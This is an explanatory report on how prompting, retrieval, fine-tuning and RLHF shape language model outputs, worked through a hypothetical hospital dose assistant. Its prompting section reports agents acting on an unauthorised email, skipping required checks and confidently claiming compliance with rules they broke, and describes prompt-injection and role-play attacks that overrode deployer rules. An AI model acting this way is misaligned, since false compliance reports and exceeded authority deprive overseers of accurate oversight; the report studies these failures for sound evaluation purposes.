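# Prompting, Retrieval, Fine-Tuning and RLHF as Ways to Control Language Model Outputs in High-Stakes Settings

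## What the four methods change and what control means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some text, it calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models. Hospitals, law firms, banks and government offices also build services on them, and in these settings a wrong answer can injure a patient or deprive a claimant of a benefit.

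An organisation in that position can shape the outputs in four main ways. It can write instructions for the model (prompting). It can search a collection of documents (the corpus) for each question and give the model the passages it finds, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), or retrieval for short. It can train the model further on example questions paired with the answers it wants (supervised fine-tuning). Or it can use a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the kind of answer people prefer. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that builds a service on it and is responsible for its use. A hospital is almost always only a deployer, which limits what it can change.

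### From text to a distribution over answers

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude a token comes to about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula: the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. For an answer to some context this becomes

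p(answer | context; weights) = p(token 1 | context; weights) × p(token 2 | context, token 1; weights) × …

and so on to the last token. The upright bar reads "given". The context is all the text the model receives when it answers, and it has parts, so the left-hand side can be spelled out:

p(answer | instructions, documents, question; weights)

The instructions include the system prompt, which contains the deployer's standing instructions and comes before the user's input. The question includes any earlier conversation. The weights, shown after the semicolon, are the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while the model answers.

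The deployer divides the context into instructions, documents and a question, but the model receives one sequence of tokens. *Beyond the Parameters* (2026), a survey of ways to enrich a model's context, defines context as this sequence. The formula does not rank an instruction above a sentence in a document. If the model usually follows the instruction when the two conflict, that is because training made it likely to.

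A user sees one draw from the distribution. Suppose a model asked about a dose assigns a probability of 0.70 to "3 grams", 0.25 to "4 grams" and the remainder to all other answers. If it is asked a hundred times, about 25 of the answers will be 4 grams. A deployer can often lower the temperature, a setting for the randomness of the draw, so that the model nearly always gives the most likely answer. This makes the answers more consistent but not more accurate. If the model had assigned 0.70 to the wrong dose, a low temperature would produce that dose almost every time. Answers can also still vary. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0, and OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for programmers, adds that behaviour changes from one model version to the next, that is, when the weights change.

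Probability in this sense measures fit to the patterns of the training text, and a false statement can fit them very well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Each answer is a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact. The paper also derives a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from its first round of training should get at least about a fifth of birthday facts wrong. This bound applies to the model before the developer has tried to correct its errors, but it explains why a deployer might not want to rely on the model's weights for an obscure and important number.

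### Which part each method changes

| Method | What it changes | When the change happens | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the instructions | when the model answers | the deployer |
| Retrieval | the documents | when the model answers | the deployer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | the weights | before the service opens | the developer; a deployer with access to training |
| RLHF | the weights | before the service opens | mostly the developer |

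*A Cracked Mirror* (2026), a study of how people perceive gender in the behaviour of language models, makes the same distinction, classing prompting and retrieval as "context injection" and everything that trains the model as fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy*, a guide for businesses, likens the difference to that between taking an exam with the textbook open and taking it after six months of classes. The comparison is useful but omits a difference in scope. A passage added to the context affects the answer to one question unless the deployer supplies it again, whereas new weights affect every answer, including answers to questions that nobody had in mind during training. *A Cracked Mirror* avoided fine-tuning partly for this reason, since changing the model would have made it harder to isolate the effect of the prompt.

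Retrieval gives the deployer less direct control than it appears to in the table. The deployer chooses the corpus and the search program, but the program selects the documents for each question. A hospital can have the right guideline in its corpus, for example, without the program ever retrieving it for the model.

Strictly speaking, RLHF is also fine-tuning, because it continues the training of an existing model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces it as "an alternative LLM fine-tuning method", and Lambert places it within "preference fine-tuning". This report names the two separately because they learn from different things. From here on, fine-tuning means supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on inputs paired with the desired outputs. RLHF means training the weights to score well on a measure learned from human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO)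 is a close relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building that measure separately.

Any deployer can write a prompt or attach a document search. Changing the weights requires either a copy of them or the developer's permission, which has become hard to get from some developers. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The Claude API, which other firms' software uses to access Anthropic's models, "does not currently offer fine-tuning", though Anthropic invites customers to ask about it. Google is more open to fine-tuning by deployers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists several sizes of Gemma 4, a family of models with public weights, and its *About preference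 tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the deployer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one. Deployers can therefore train some models on preferences themselves, but most rely on the RLHF already in their model and never see the judgements behind it.

### How the question looked in 2023

The list of methods depends on who compiles it. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, a primer on how developers keep a model from producing harmful text (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023). It describes four techniques. The first is editing the pre-training data, the general text from which a model first learns. The second is supervised fine-tuning. The third is RLHF, which the primer groups with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's variant in which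 a model judges outputs against written principles. The fourth is "prompt and output controls", mainly filters that screen or rewrite what a user types before the model receives it, or check the answer before the user sees it.

That list omits a deployer's own instructions. It also omits retrieval, except for an endnote on research into grounding answers in factual sources, although researchers had been publishing on retrieval since 2020. The omission makes sense given the primer's question, because the dangers it named included toxic language and help for criminals as well as inaccurate information, and better documents don't prevent the first two. A hospital's users mean well, so it worries instead about a plausible wrong number. The hospital also cannot change the pre-training data, so retrieval replaces the primer's first technique.

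The filters remain useful, but they work on a different part of the system. A textbook chapter from the publisher Manning lists four places to intervene: the training data, two stages of training, and ordinary code that intercepts the outputs afterwards. Such code does not change the model's distribution over answers. It is an external check, meaning a rule, program or person outside the model that can block or correct an output.

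### Four things one may want to control

In a hypothetical case, a hospital builds an assistant that answers staff questions about drug doses. Last month the hospital cut its daily limit for one drug from 4 grams to 3, while most published sources still give 4. The assistant must use the current local limit. It must answer in a fixed format that gives the drug, limit, unit, and the title and date of the source document. If a question lacks patient data that affect the dose, such as body weight or kidney function, the assistant must refer the question to a pharmacist. Staff must never see it recommend a dose above the limit.

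The demand for the current limit concerns facts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), following earlier work by Huang and colleagues, separates factuality errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied context or instructions. If the assistant answers "4 grams" with the new guideline in its context, it agrees with most of the literature but makes a faithfulness error. If somebody forgot to remove the old guideline from the corpus, the assistant can reproduce it faithfully and still give the wrong dose for this hospital. Control over facts therefore means controlling which source counts and, separately, whether the answer follows it.

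Form is the easiest of the four to test, because a short program can check whether all the fields are present. But it is a poor guide to the other three, because an answer with every field in place and a properly dated source looks trustworthy whether or not the figure came from that source.

The hand-over rule governs conduct, as do rules on what the assistant should refuse and how it should speak to a worried relative. Conduct is harder to specify than form because no policy lists every case. A policy may not state, for example, whether a body weight from three years ago counts as missing. A hand-over rule can also fail by making the assistant answer too often or too rarely. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. A dose assistant that refers every question to the pharmacist would also avoid errors, but it would be useless. *Can Language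 Models Learn When to Abstain?* treats this as a trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors, and the hospital has to decide how to balance the two.

The ban on doses above the limit differs from the rules of conduct in how much failure the hospital can tolerate. A few needless calls to the pharmacist each day are only a nuisance, but a single overdose on the assistant's advice would be a disaster, even if the assistant's average performance over the year were excellent.

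The four methods do not meet these targets equally well. OpenAI's guidance is roughly to change the context when knowledge is missing or outdated, and to train the model when its format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent. This guidance does not cover the absolute limit.

### Less likely and impossible

Prompting, retrieval, fine-tuning and RLHF all move probability from some answers to others. Lambert describes the last stage of RLHF as shifting the weights "to make good tokens more likely", and preference tuning at Google Cloud teaches a model to produce preferred answers with higher probability and the others with lower. None of the four methods reduces an answer's probability to zero, because the final step in a standard model, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities that are above zero for every token. Ji and colleagues similarly wrote that whether a control works may be a question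 of how often undesirable text appears, and that even the best controls cannot guarantee that it never will.

How much this matters depends on how many questions the model answers. Suppose good instructions and careful training reduce the chance of a dangerous answer to 1 in 10,000. If staff ask 1,000 questions a day, the hospital should still expect one such answer every ten days, or about 36 a year.

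To rule the answer out, the hospital needs an external check. A short program can read the dose from its field, compare it with the limit in the hospital's own database and withhold anything higher. The model is still as likely to write "4 grams", but nobody will read it if the program works and the database is right. The fixed format helps because the program might not find the number in free prose. The guarantee covers only what the program tests, so a dose that is under the limit but wrong for a child would still get through. Some checks offer no guarantee at all. The toxicity filters in the CSET primer are themselves trained models that make errors, so they only lower the odds of a bad output further.

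### How much error a setting can bear

Whether making an error less likely is enough depends on how much harm the error would do. A setting is high-stakes when an error does far more harm than a correct answer does good. The stakes depend on the task rather than the sector, so even a hospital has low-stakes tasks, such as drafting the canteen menu.

OpenAI works through a case from customer service. When the model resolves a query that a member of staff would otherwise have handled, the company saves $20. When it fails, the usual result is a needless transfer to a human, at $40. In 5% of failures the customer is so annoyed as to leave for good, which costs $1,000. The average failure therefore costs

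0.95 × $40 + 0.05 × $1,000 = $38 + $50 = $88.

If G is the gain from a success, L is the average loss from a failure and a is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right, then the expected result per case is a × G − (1 − a) × L. This is zero when a = L / (G + L), which here is 88 / 108, or 81.5%. Above this accuracy the service makes money; at 85% it makes $3.80 per case. One failure in twenty accounts for more than half of the loss.

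If the rare loss rises from $1,000 to $100,000 and nothing else changes, the average failure costs $38 + $5,000 = $5,038, and break-even accuracy becomes 5,038 / 5,058, or about 99.6%. The larger sum is closer to the cost of a serious injury than to that of a lost customer. The hospital breaks even at about four failures in a thousand cases, compared with 185 for the company. At 85% accuracy, which was profitable for the company, the hospital would lose about $739 per question.

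An accuracy of 99.6% is also hard to demonstrate. OpenAI suggests a baseline of 20 or more test questions for early work on a prompt, which is sensible. But 20 correct answers out of 20 only rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 14%. To rule out one above 0.4%, the hospital would need roughly 760 consecutive correct answers, to questions that resemble what its staff really ask. OpenAI also says in its guide that language models are "unlikely to get to 99.999%" with off-the-shelf methods. The guide's examples date from GPT-4 Turbo, and current models do better on many tasks, but demonstrating 99.6% accuracy takes just as many questions with a better model.

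The same formula gives a rule for single answers. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. The model then scores one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and loses t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. In the customer-service case a failure costs 4.4 times what a success earns, and a penalty of 4.4 points corresponds to t = 81.5%, the same as the break-even figure. With the $100,000 loss, the penalty is about 252 points and the threshold is 99.6%. Under this rule the dose assistant would hand over whenever its confidence fell short of the threshold, even if it had all the patient data. The rule depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that reports 99.9% confidence but is right nine times out of ten would pass the 99.6% threshold and still get one answer in ten wrong.

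The arithmetic is also open to a moral objection. In customer service, the company that saves the $20 also bears the $1,000 loss. In a hospital, the institution gets the saving while the patient suffers the injury, so a positive balance does not show that the service is acceptable. The calculation is therefore more useful for rejecting a design than for approving one.

A second way to improve the balance is to make failures cheaper instead of rarer. The company in OpenAI's example judged that 85% accuracy could be acceptable if most of the remaining cases were transferred early to a human. Where a mistake was very expensive, such as wrongly resolving a fraud case, it put a person in charge and used the model as an assistant. The dose checker also makes failures cheaper. If it turned nine in ten of the $100,000 failures into ordinary $40 ones, the average failure would cost about $540, and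 break-even accuracy would fall from 99.6% to 96.4% without any change to the model.

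## Prompting as control by instruction

Every deployer writes a prompt, including those who also retrieve documents or train their own model. The hospital can change the dose assistant's instructions and see new behaviour the same day, without training data or access to the weights. Predicting how closely the assistant will follow the new instructions is much harder.

### What goes into a prompt

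The core of a prompt is plain instruction. The hospital's system prompt might describe the assistant's task, list the fields each answer must contain, and state the hand-over rule for questions that lack patient data.

The deployer can add worked examples to the prompt, each a sample question followed by the answer it should get. One example might show a question that omits body weight, followed by a referral. The model continues the pattern as it would continue any other text. Examples help when a standard is easier to show than to describe. However, they lengthen the context for every question, and the model may pick up an accidental feature of the examples. If the only two examples about children both end in a referral, the assistant may start referring every question about a child.

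An output schema formally describes an answer's fields and what each may contain. The deployer can put it in the prompt as a request. Many services can also enforce it by using ordinary software to block, at each step, any token that would break the format. The software then guarantees the format but nothing else. For example, if a schema allows only "answer" or "refer" in a status field, the model could still pick the wrong one.

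### Which instruction wins

A model can receive conflicting instructions from different parties. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes the usual ranking, which puts the developer's baseline rules first, the deployer's system prompt second and the user's requests last. If a nurse types "skip the pharmacist and just give me the number", the model should keep to the hospital's hand-over rule. If the hospital's prompt conflicts with one of the developer's safety rules, the model should follow the developer's rule. The hospital may not know every rule that outranks its own, because most developers keep their system prompts confidential.

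This ranking comes from training, mostly of the kind that also teaches a model to follow instructions. Markers in the context show who wrote which part, and training makes the model likely to favour the part marked as the system prompt. Nothing in the mechanism forces it to do so, whereas computer permissions stop an ordinary user from opening an administrator's file whatever he types.

Studies disagree on how well the ranking holds. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and sorted their claims about what system-level instructions can achieve. Some papers reported that explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent. Others found only moderate accuracy when instructions conflicted, and some found models that followed the lower-ranked instruction more reliably than the higher one. Because the review does not pool measurements, it cannot show how often a current model fails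 to follow the ranking. It does support Neumann and colleagues' warning to regulators that treating a system prompt as a description of what the system does may give a "false sense of control".

### How far one instruction moves the odds

A coding agent is a model that writes and edits software by itself, and it reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether an agent would follow a trivial rule in such a file, which was to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) with a particular comment. Without the rule, the comment appeared in none of 524 functions. With the rule at the top of a 250-line file, it appeared in 67.7% of 529 functions. The instruction made the comment much more likely but did not guarantee it, even though the rule was too simple to misunderstand.

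McMillan then varied factors that programmers usually worry about. The length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule within it, and the presence of a second file with the opposite instruction had no detectable effect on compliance. The task mattered far more, with compliance at 84% when the agent built a simple button and 45% when it reorganised an existing page. Most of these sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The later Opus 4.7 complied 82% of the time when it produced code, but it ran on a different version of the surrounding software, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model.

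Prohibitions work better, at least when a user asks outright for something forbidden. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write 300 policies for imaginary business assistants in 30 industries, with rules such as a ban on giving legal advice, and then tested models with requests that plainly broke those rules. GPT-4o clearly violated the policy in 9.6% of its answers when it had not received the policy, and in 0.2% when the policy was in the system prompt. The rate for Qwen3 32B, a model with public weights, fell from 19% to 1%. With the policy in place, all six models stayed below 4%, although the highest rate was 12.4% when borderline answers were included.

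These results are a good argument for prompting, because a paragraph that the deployer could have written in an afternoon removed more than nine in ten of the clear violations by GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B. They also suggest why McMillan's agent did worse. A request for legal advice cues the model to apply the ban on legal advice, but nothing in the twelfth function of a long session cues the agent to apply a rule about comments.

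### Many rules at once

Real system prompts contain dozens of rules, and small failure rates compound. If a model follows each of N rules with probability p, and failures are independent, it follows all of them with probability p^N. With 80 rules, a model that follows each one 99% of the time has about a 45% chance of following them all (0.99^80). At 95% per rule, the chance is 1.7%. To follow all 80 rules in nine answers out of ten, the model would need to follow each one about 99.87% of the time.

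*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) measured in July 2026 how often models follow every rule in a prompt as the number of rules grows. Five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, all of which a program could check: a range for the word count, a fixed opening word and closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs, no exclamation marks, and a growing list of words to include or avoid. Each model wrote 160 essays at each number of rules, for a total of 4,800. An essay counted as perfect only if it broke no rule.

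| Share of perfect answers | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, 99% per rule | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| Calculated, 95% per rule | 60% | 36% | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
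| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules the five models together produced four perfect essays out of 800, and from 120 rules onwards they produced none. The stronger models' success rates fell faster than they would have if each rule had the same independent chance of being followed. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote perfect essays 93.8% of the time at 10 rules, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, 60% of its essays would have been perfect at 80 rules, but none of the 160 were. The added rules may have been harder, but it fits the results better if each new rule made the models less likely to follow the others, because Eliav found the same collapse by 80 rules when counting only the five structural rules that were in every prompt. Part of the effect may be specific to this task, since dozens of compulsory words have to fit into an essay of limited length.

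Eliav set out the rules as a bulleted list, plain text, prose and a table, and no format consistently produced the best adherence. At 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised adherence for two models and lowered it for two others, by up to 8.7 percentage points. Eliav advises deployers to redesign a prompt at around 40 rules, for instance by splitting the rules across several steps, instead of refining it, but did not test whether splitting works.

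The exact thresholds are specific to these models and to rules about words. A perfect score is also a severe standard, since it counts a stray exclamation mark as heavily as an overdose. The practical lesson for the hospital is to keep the prompt short. If a schema can enforce the format, the prompt needs no formatting rules. If the model followed each of a dozen remaining rules 99% of the time, it would follow all of them in about 89% of answers.

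### Rules that nobody can count

Eliav could test only rules that a program can check, but many important hospital rules concern manner or judgement. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) examined such rules by comparing an agent's conversations with its system prompt. The agent, built on GPT-4o, was used in a randomized trial in which young adults spent four days thinking about their careers, either by talking with it or by answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. Two people coded a sample of turns, and language models that agreed well enough with them coded all 17,930 turns. The trial team had rewritten the prompt between two rounds, so the audit could also show which behaviours changed with the wording.

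The agent's countable behaviours changed considerably with changes to the prompt. The first prompt asked the agent to avoid long responses, and 24% of its replies had two sentences or fewer. The second prompt set a limit of one or two sentences, and 72% of replies complied. The share of replies containing advice fell from 20% to 8% after the team dropped the instruction to offer suggestions. The agent used the crisis script's fixed wording in the few turns where a participant's words called for it.

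The second prompt also instructed the agent to ask "gently challenging" questions. It did so in 1.2% of its turns, compared with 1.1% in the first round, when the prompt had no such instruction. More than half the participants finished all four sessions without being asked one. The agent was also instructed not to validate everything participants said. It still praised them in 52% of its turns, down from 84% under a milder instruction.

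The agent did not always follow instructions, even when compliance could be checked by counting. The first prompt told it to ask one question at a time, but about 40% of its turns contained several. Compliance also declined over a session. Early on, 82% of replies kept to the length limit, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. McMillan saw a similar decline among coding agents, whose odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis, and it varied widely between tasks.

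The audit is limited because the participants changed along with the prompt, the two human coders agreed least on what counts as a challenge, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Even allowing for these weaknesses, 1.2% is too low to count as following the prompt, though a newer model might do better. Nepal and colleagues advise deployers to replace rules about manner with rules they can count, such as at most one phrase of praise per reply. They say this will make failures noticeable, but they do not promise that a model will follow the new rules more often.

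They also found a possible harm that better obedience would not have prevented, because the agent was following its instructions. Both prompts instructed the agent to get each participant to settle on a goal or a plan. It asked again when people hesitated, and in the larger round, the participants it pressed most ended up with the most doubt about their careers. This is a correlation, and the agent would naturally have pressed hesitant people more.

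### Long documents and competing text

Organisations already have their rules in handbooks, which they can give to a model. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 65 office tasks in finance, insurance, logistics, human resources and medical billing. In each task, an agent with access to files, email and similar services had to do routine work according to a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Experts wrote ten base handbooks, and every task changed details such as spending thresholds or who could approve a dismissal, so a model could not rely on a policy it had seen before. Programs then checked 824 criteria across all tasks, more than a quarter of which covered things the agent must not do. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion for its task, about 13 on average.

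In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting did best of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2% of its attempts. Most other leading models passed fewer than 25%. Many failures were narrow. If attempts that missed only one criterion are counted as passes, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rises from 21.9% to about 46%, but what it missed was often an approval or an instruction to stop. A month earlier, no model had passed more than 22%, so models are improving quickly at these tasks.

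Panavas and colleagues found four patterns in the failed attempts. Sometimes the agent followed a message in its inbox instead of the standing rule. One handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but when a different person, a vice-president, ordered one by email, GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt they examined. In one of these, it had searched for the required authorisation and found none. In other cases, the agent checked a fact and then acted against the result. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had approved a $7,500 expense and found that it was the junior analyst who had incurred it, but mistook him for the financial controller in its reasoning and cleared the expense.

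Other agents skipped the check and carried on as if it had succeeded. A pharmacy handbook required laboratory results no more than six months old, and a hold if they were older. The result on file was one day too old, and the file's name included the date, but Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request to the insurer without opening the file. In the fourth pattern, which appeared in nearly all the failures, the agent finished by confidently reporting that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. A deployer who audits a service by reading the model's summaries would have missed most of these failures.

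The score is a poor guide to how a dose assistant would perform, because these agents had to find the handbook, read it and then make about 30 tool calls, while the assistant answers one question from a short prompt. The patterns are more likely to carry over. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, November 2026) found something similar with newer models. The best of the twelve models it tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 70% of tasks across simulated services such as email and calendars. In tasks with added instructions about how to do the work, 30.6% of failed attempts reached the right result but broke one of those instructions. Annotators designed the instructions to trip up a strong model, so the figure probably overstates the problem in everyday use.

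The vice-president's email was an honest mistake about authority, but a hostile message could work the same way. Any text in the context can shift the probabilities, including a sentence planted to override the deployer's rules, which is called prompt injection. Users can also try to override the rules directly. The policies that held well against single requests also held in ordinary conversations of a few turns, where Varshney and colleagues recorded clear violations in 0.1% to 7.9% of cases. But when another model planned the conversation as an attack, with up to five strategies of up to seven turns each, at least one strategy succeeded against 25% of the rules for GPT-4o and 84% for Qwen3 8B. Role-play was among the most effective strategies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the model that judged the answers agreed only moderately with human reviewers, but the gap between ordinary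 and hostile use is too wide for either limitation to explain.

### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

The prompts in these experiments were mostly somebody's best attempt, and a deployer can improve on a first attempt systematically. GEPA, a program that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, does this by having a language model read written feedback and revise the prompt:

1. The deployer supplies a simple prompt, a set of example tasks and a scoring function that returns a number and a written comment, such as "the answer omits the date of the source". GEPA reserves some of the examples for comparing prompts.
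2. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the original. It chooses among prompts that have the top score on at least one reserved example, and favours those that lead on many.
3. It runs the chosen prompt on a few of the other examples and collects the model's reasoning, answers, scores and comments.
4. A language model reads this material next to the prompt, works out which wording led to which failure, and writes a new version.
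5. GEPA runs the new version on the same few examples. If the score rises, the version joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the reserved examples.
6. When the budget of trial runs is used up, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the reserved examples.

The second step keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but has solved something the others cannot. In a comparison on four tasks, GEPA's method gained 12 points, while always revising the best overall prompt gained 6.

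Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to adjust the weights instead of the prompt. RLHF is one form of reinforcement learning, but here the scores came from automatic checks. Across six sets of tasks, the small model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 with its original prompts and weights, 48.9 after reinforcement learning and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 trial runs on each set, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. The headline figure of up to 35 times fewer runs comes from a set on which GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs.

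This is very good news for a deployer with no access to the weights, but the evidence is limited. The comparison covers one model with 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Reinforcement learning scored higher on competition mathematics, 38 to 32. Every task had a reliable automatic scoring method, which a hospital would have to build for itself. GEPA also raised the larger GPT-4.1 mini's score from 53.0 to 65.2, but this result was not compared with training.

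The gains were largest on questions that need two rounds of searching, where the new prompt specified what the second search should look for. They were smallest, for both models, on the test of following precise instructions, where Qwen3 8B gained 1.7 points and GPT-4.1 mini gained 4.9. GEPA seems to be better at supplying missing know-how than at making a model follow instructions more closely.

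Agrawal and colleagues also ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would make a prompt worse. Scattering a few facts through the prompt, such as that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Most of its answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a result. It took a search to find that wording, and an ordinary edit will rarely do so much damage. But a careful reader would have approved the wording, so deployers should rerun their tests after every change and keep a dated copy of each version.

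### The hand-over rule

A first draft of the hospital's rule might read "refer to a pharmacist where appropriate". That is a rule of manner, and the career agent's record suggests that it could fail for months before anybody noticed. A countable version would name the drugs whose dose depends on weight, set a time limit for the measurement, such as 30 days, and require the status "refer" with a fixed sentence whenever there is no weight within that limit, even if there is one from three years ago. The career agent followed this kind of instruction, with fixed wording for a defined trigger, in its crisis scripts.

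The pharmacy case shows that the model can skip the check even when the instruction is worded precisely. The hospital could therefore require each answer to include the weight the model used and the date it was measured, so that an empty field would reveal a skipped check. A program should compare any values the model enters with the patient's record, because agents readily reported compliance they had not achieved.

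It is harder for a model to notice that something is missing. Yang and colleagues built tasks that lacked a detail only the user knew, and told the models to ask for anything they could not find. In 29.5% of attempts, the model never consulted the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of those in which the user replied. GPT-6 Astra consulted the user in 96% of attempts, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in only 48%. For the hospital's assistant, changing the model would help far more than rewording the rule. If 100 of the hospital's 1,000 daily questions lacked patient data, and the assistant noticed at the same rates, it would give a dose without the data 4 times a day with GPT-6 Astra and 52 times with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

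The hospital needs to measure for itself how often the assistant follows its instructions, using test questions like those its staff ask. Half the questions should include all the patient data, because an assistant that refers every question would get a perfect score on those with missing data. Some should come late in a long conversation, and some should include a doctor who insists on a number. If adherence falls in long conversations, the hospital can start a new one for each question. If the assistant still too often fails to notice that a patient's weight is missing, the question form can require it, so that the check no longer depends on the model.

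## Retrieval as control by supplied documents

The dose assistant's prompt contains only the dose limits that someone types in, and a hospital stocks hundreds of drugs whose limits change at different times. Retrieval takes the limits from the hospital's own documents, so when the limit for one drug falls from 4 grams to 3, staff replace a file without changing the prompt or the model. Retrieval relies on several smaller programs that run in sequence, and any of them can drop the new limit before it reaches the answer.

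### From a file to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits each document into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few hundred words. If a dose table has the drug's name at the top of a page and the limit at the bottom, cutting at a fixed length can produce a passage with the text "maximum 3 g in 24 hours" but not the drug's name. Cutting at headings avoids most of these errors.

An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar things get similar vectors. When a nurse asks a question, the same model converts the question too, and the search program looks for the passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

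similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line removes the effect of their lengths. A value near 1 means the vectors point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Vector search can match a question about acetaminophen to a guideline that only uses the name paracetamol, but it is poor at detecting small, important differences. The hospital's old and new guidelines differ by one digit and a date, so their vectors are almost identical, and the formula does not favour the newer one.

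Keyword search is older and matches the words themselves. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and matches count for less in long passages. Matching exact words suits drug names and product codes. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings, often by giving each passage 1 / (60 + its rank) for each list and adding the two values. A passage that ranks fifth in both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, and beats one that ranks first in one list and thirtieth in the other (1/61 + 1/90, or 0.028).

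A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder the best few dozen results. It reads the question and each passage together and scores the match, which is slower than comparing vectors computed in advance but more accurate. The program inserts the top few passages into the context, preferably with their titles and dates, and the language model answers. A passage with the new limit makes "3 grams" more likely, but the model can still produce "4 grams" from its weights.

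### Finding the passage and using it

The accuracy of such a system has two parts. Let r be the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage, a the accuracy when it does, and b the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b.

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly. Suppose it also answers 40% of the rest correctly, because it can sometimes answer from its training. Overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, 105 are wrong. The model had the right passage in its context for 45 of them, and the search failed for the other 60.

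A deployer who knows only the overall accuracy of 89.5% cannot tell which part to repair. Raising the search rate to 95% would bring accuracy to about 92%, and so would raising a to 98%. The deployer could also have the assistant refer a question to a person whenever the search fails. Of 1,000 questions, the assistant would then answer 855 correctly and 45 wrongly, and refer 100, including 40 it would have answered correctly. This would reduce errors from 105 to 45, but only 95% of its answers would be correct, far below the 99.6% at which the hospital broke even.

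That option also needs some way to detect a failed search, which is difficult because a search program ranks passages and always puts one first. Unless the deployer sets a minimum score, the model receives its five passages even if none is relevant to the question, and the answer still comes with a title, a date and a link. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool named a real case by another judge, with a real citation. The plaintiff's name was William Luther, and the text of the case used the word "judge" nine times, which was probably enough to make it a close match. A minimum score would not help with the hospital's old guideline either, since that document matches the question extremely well.

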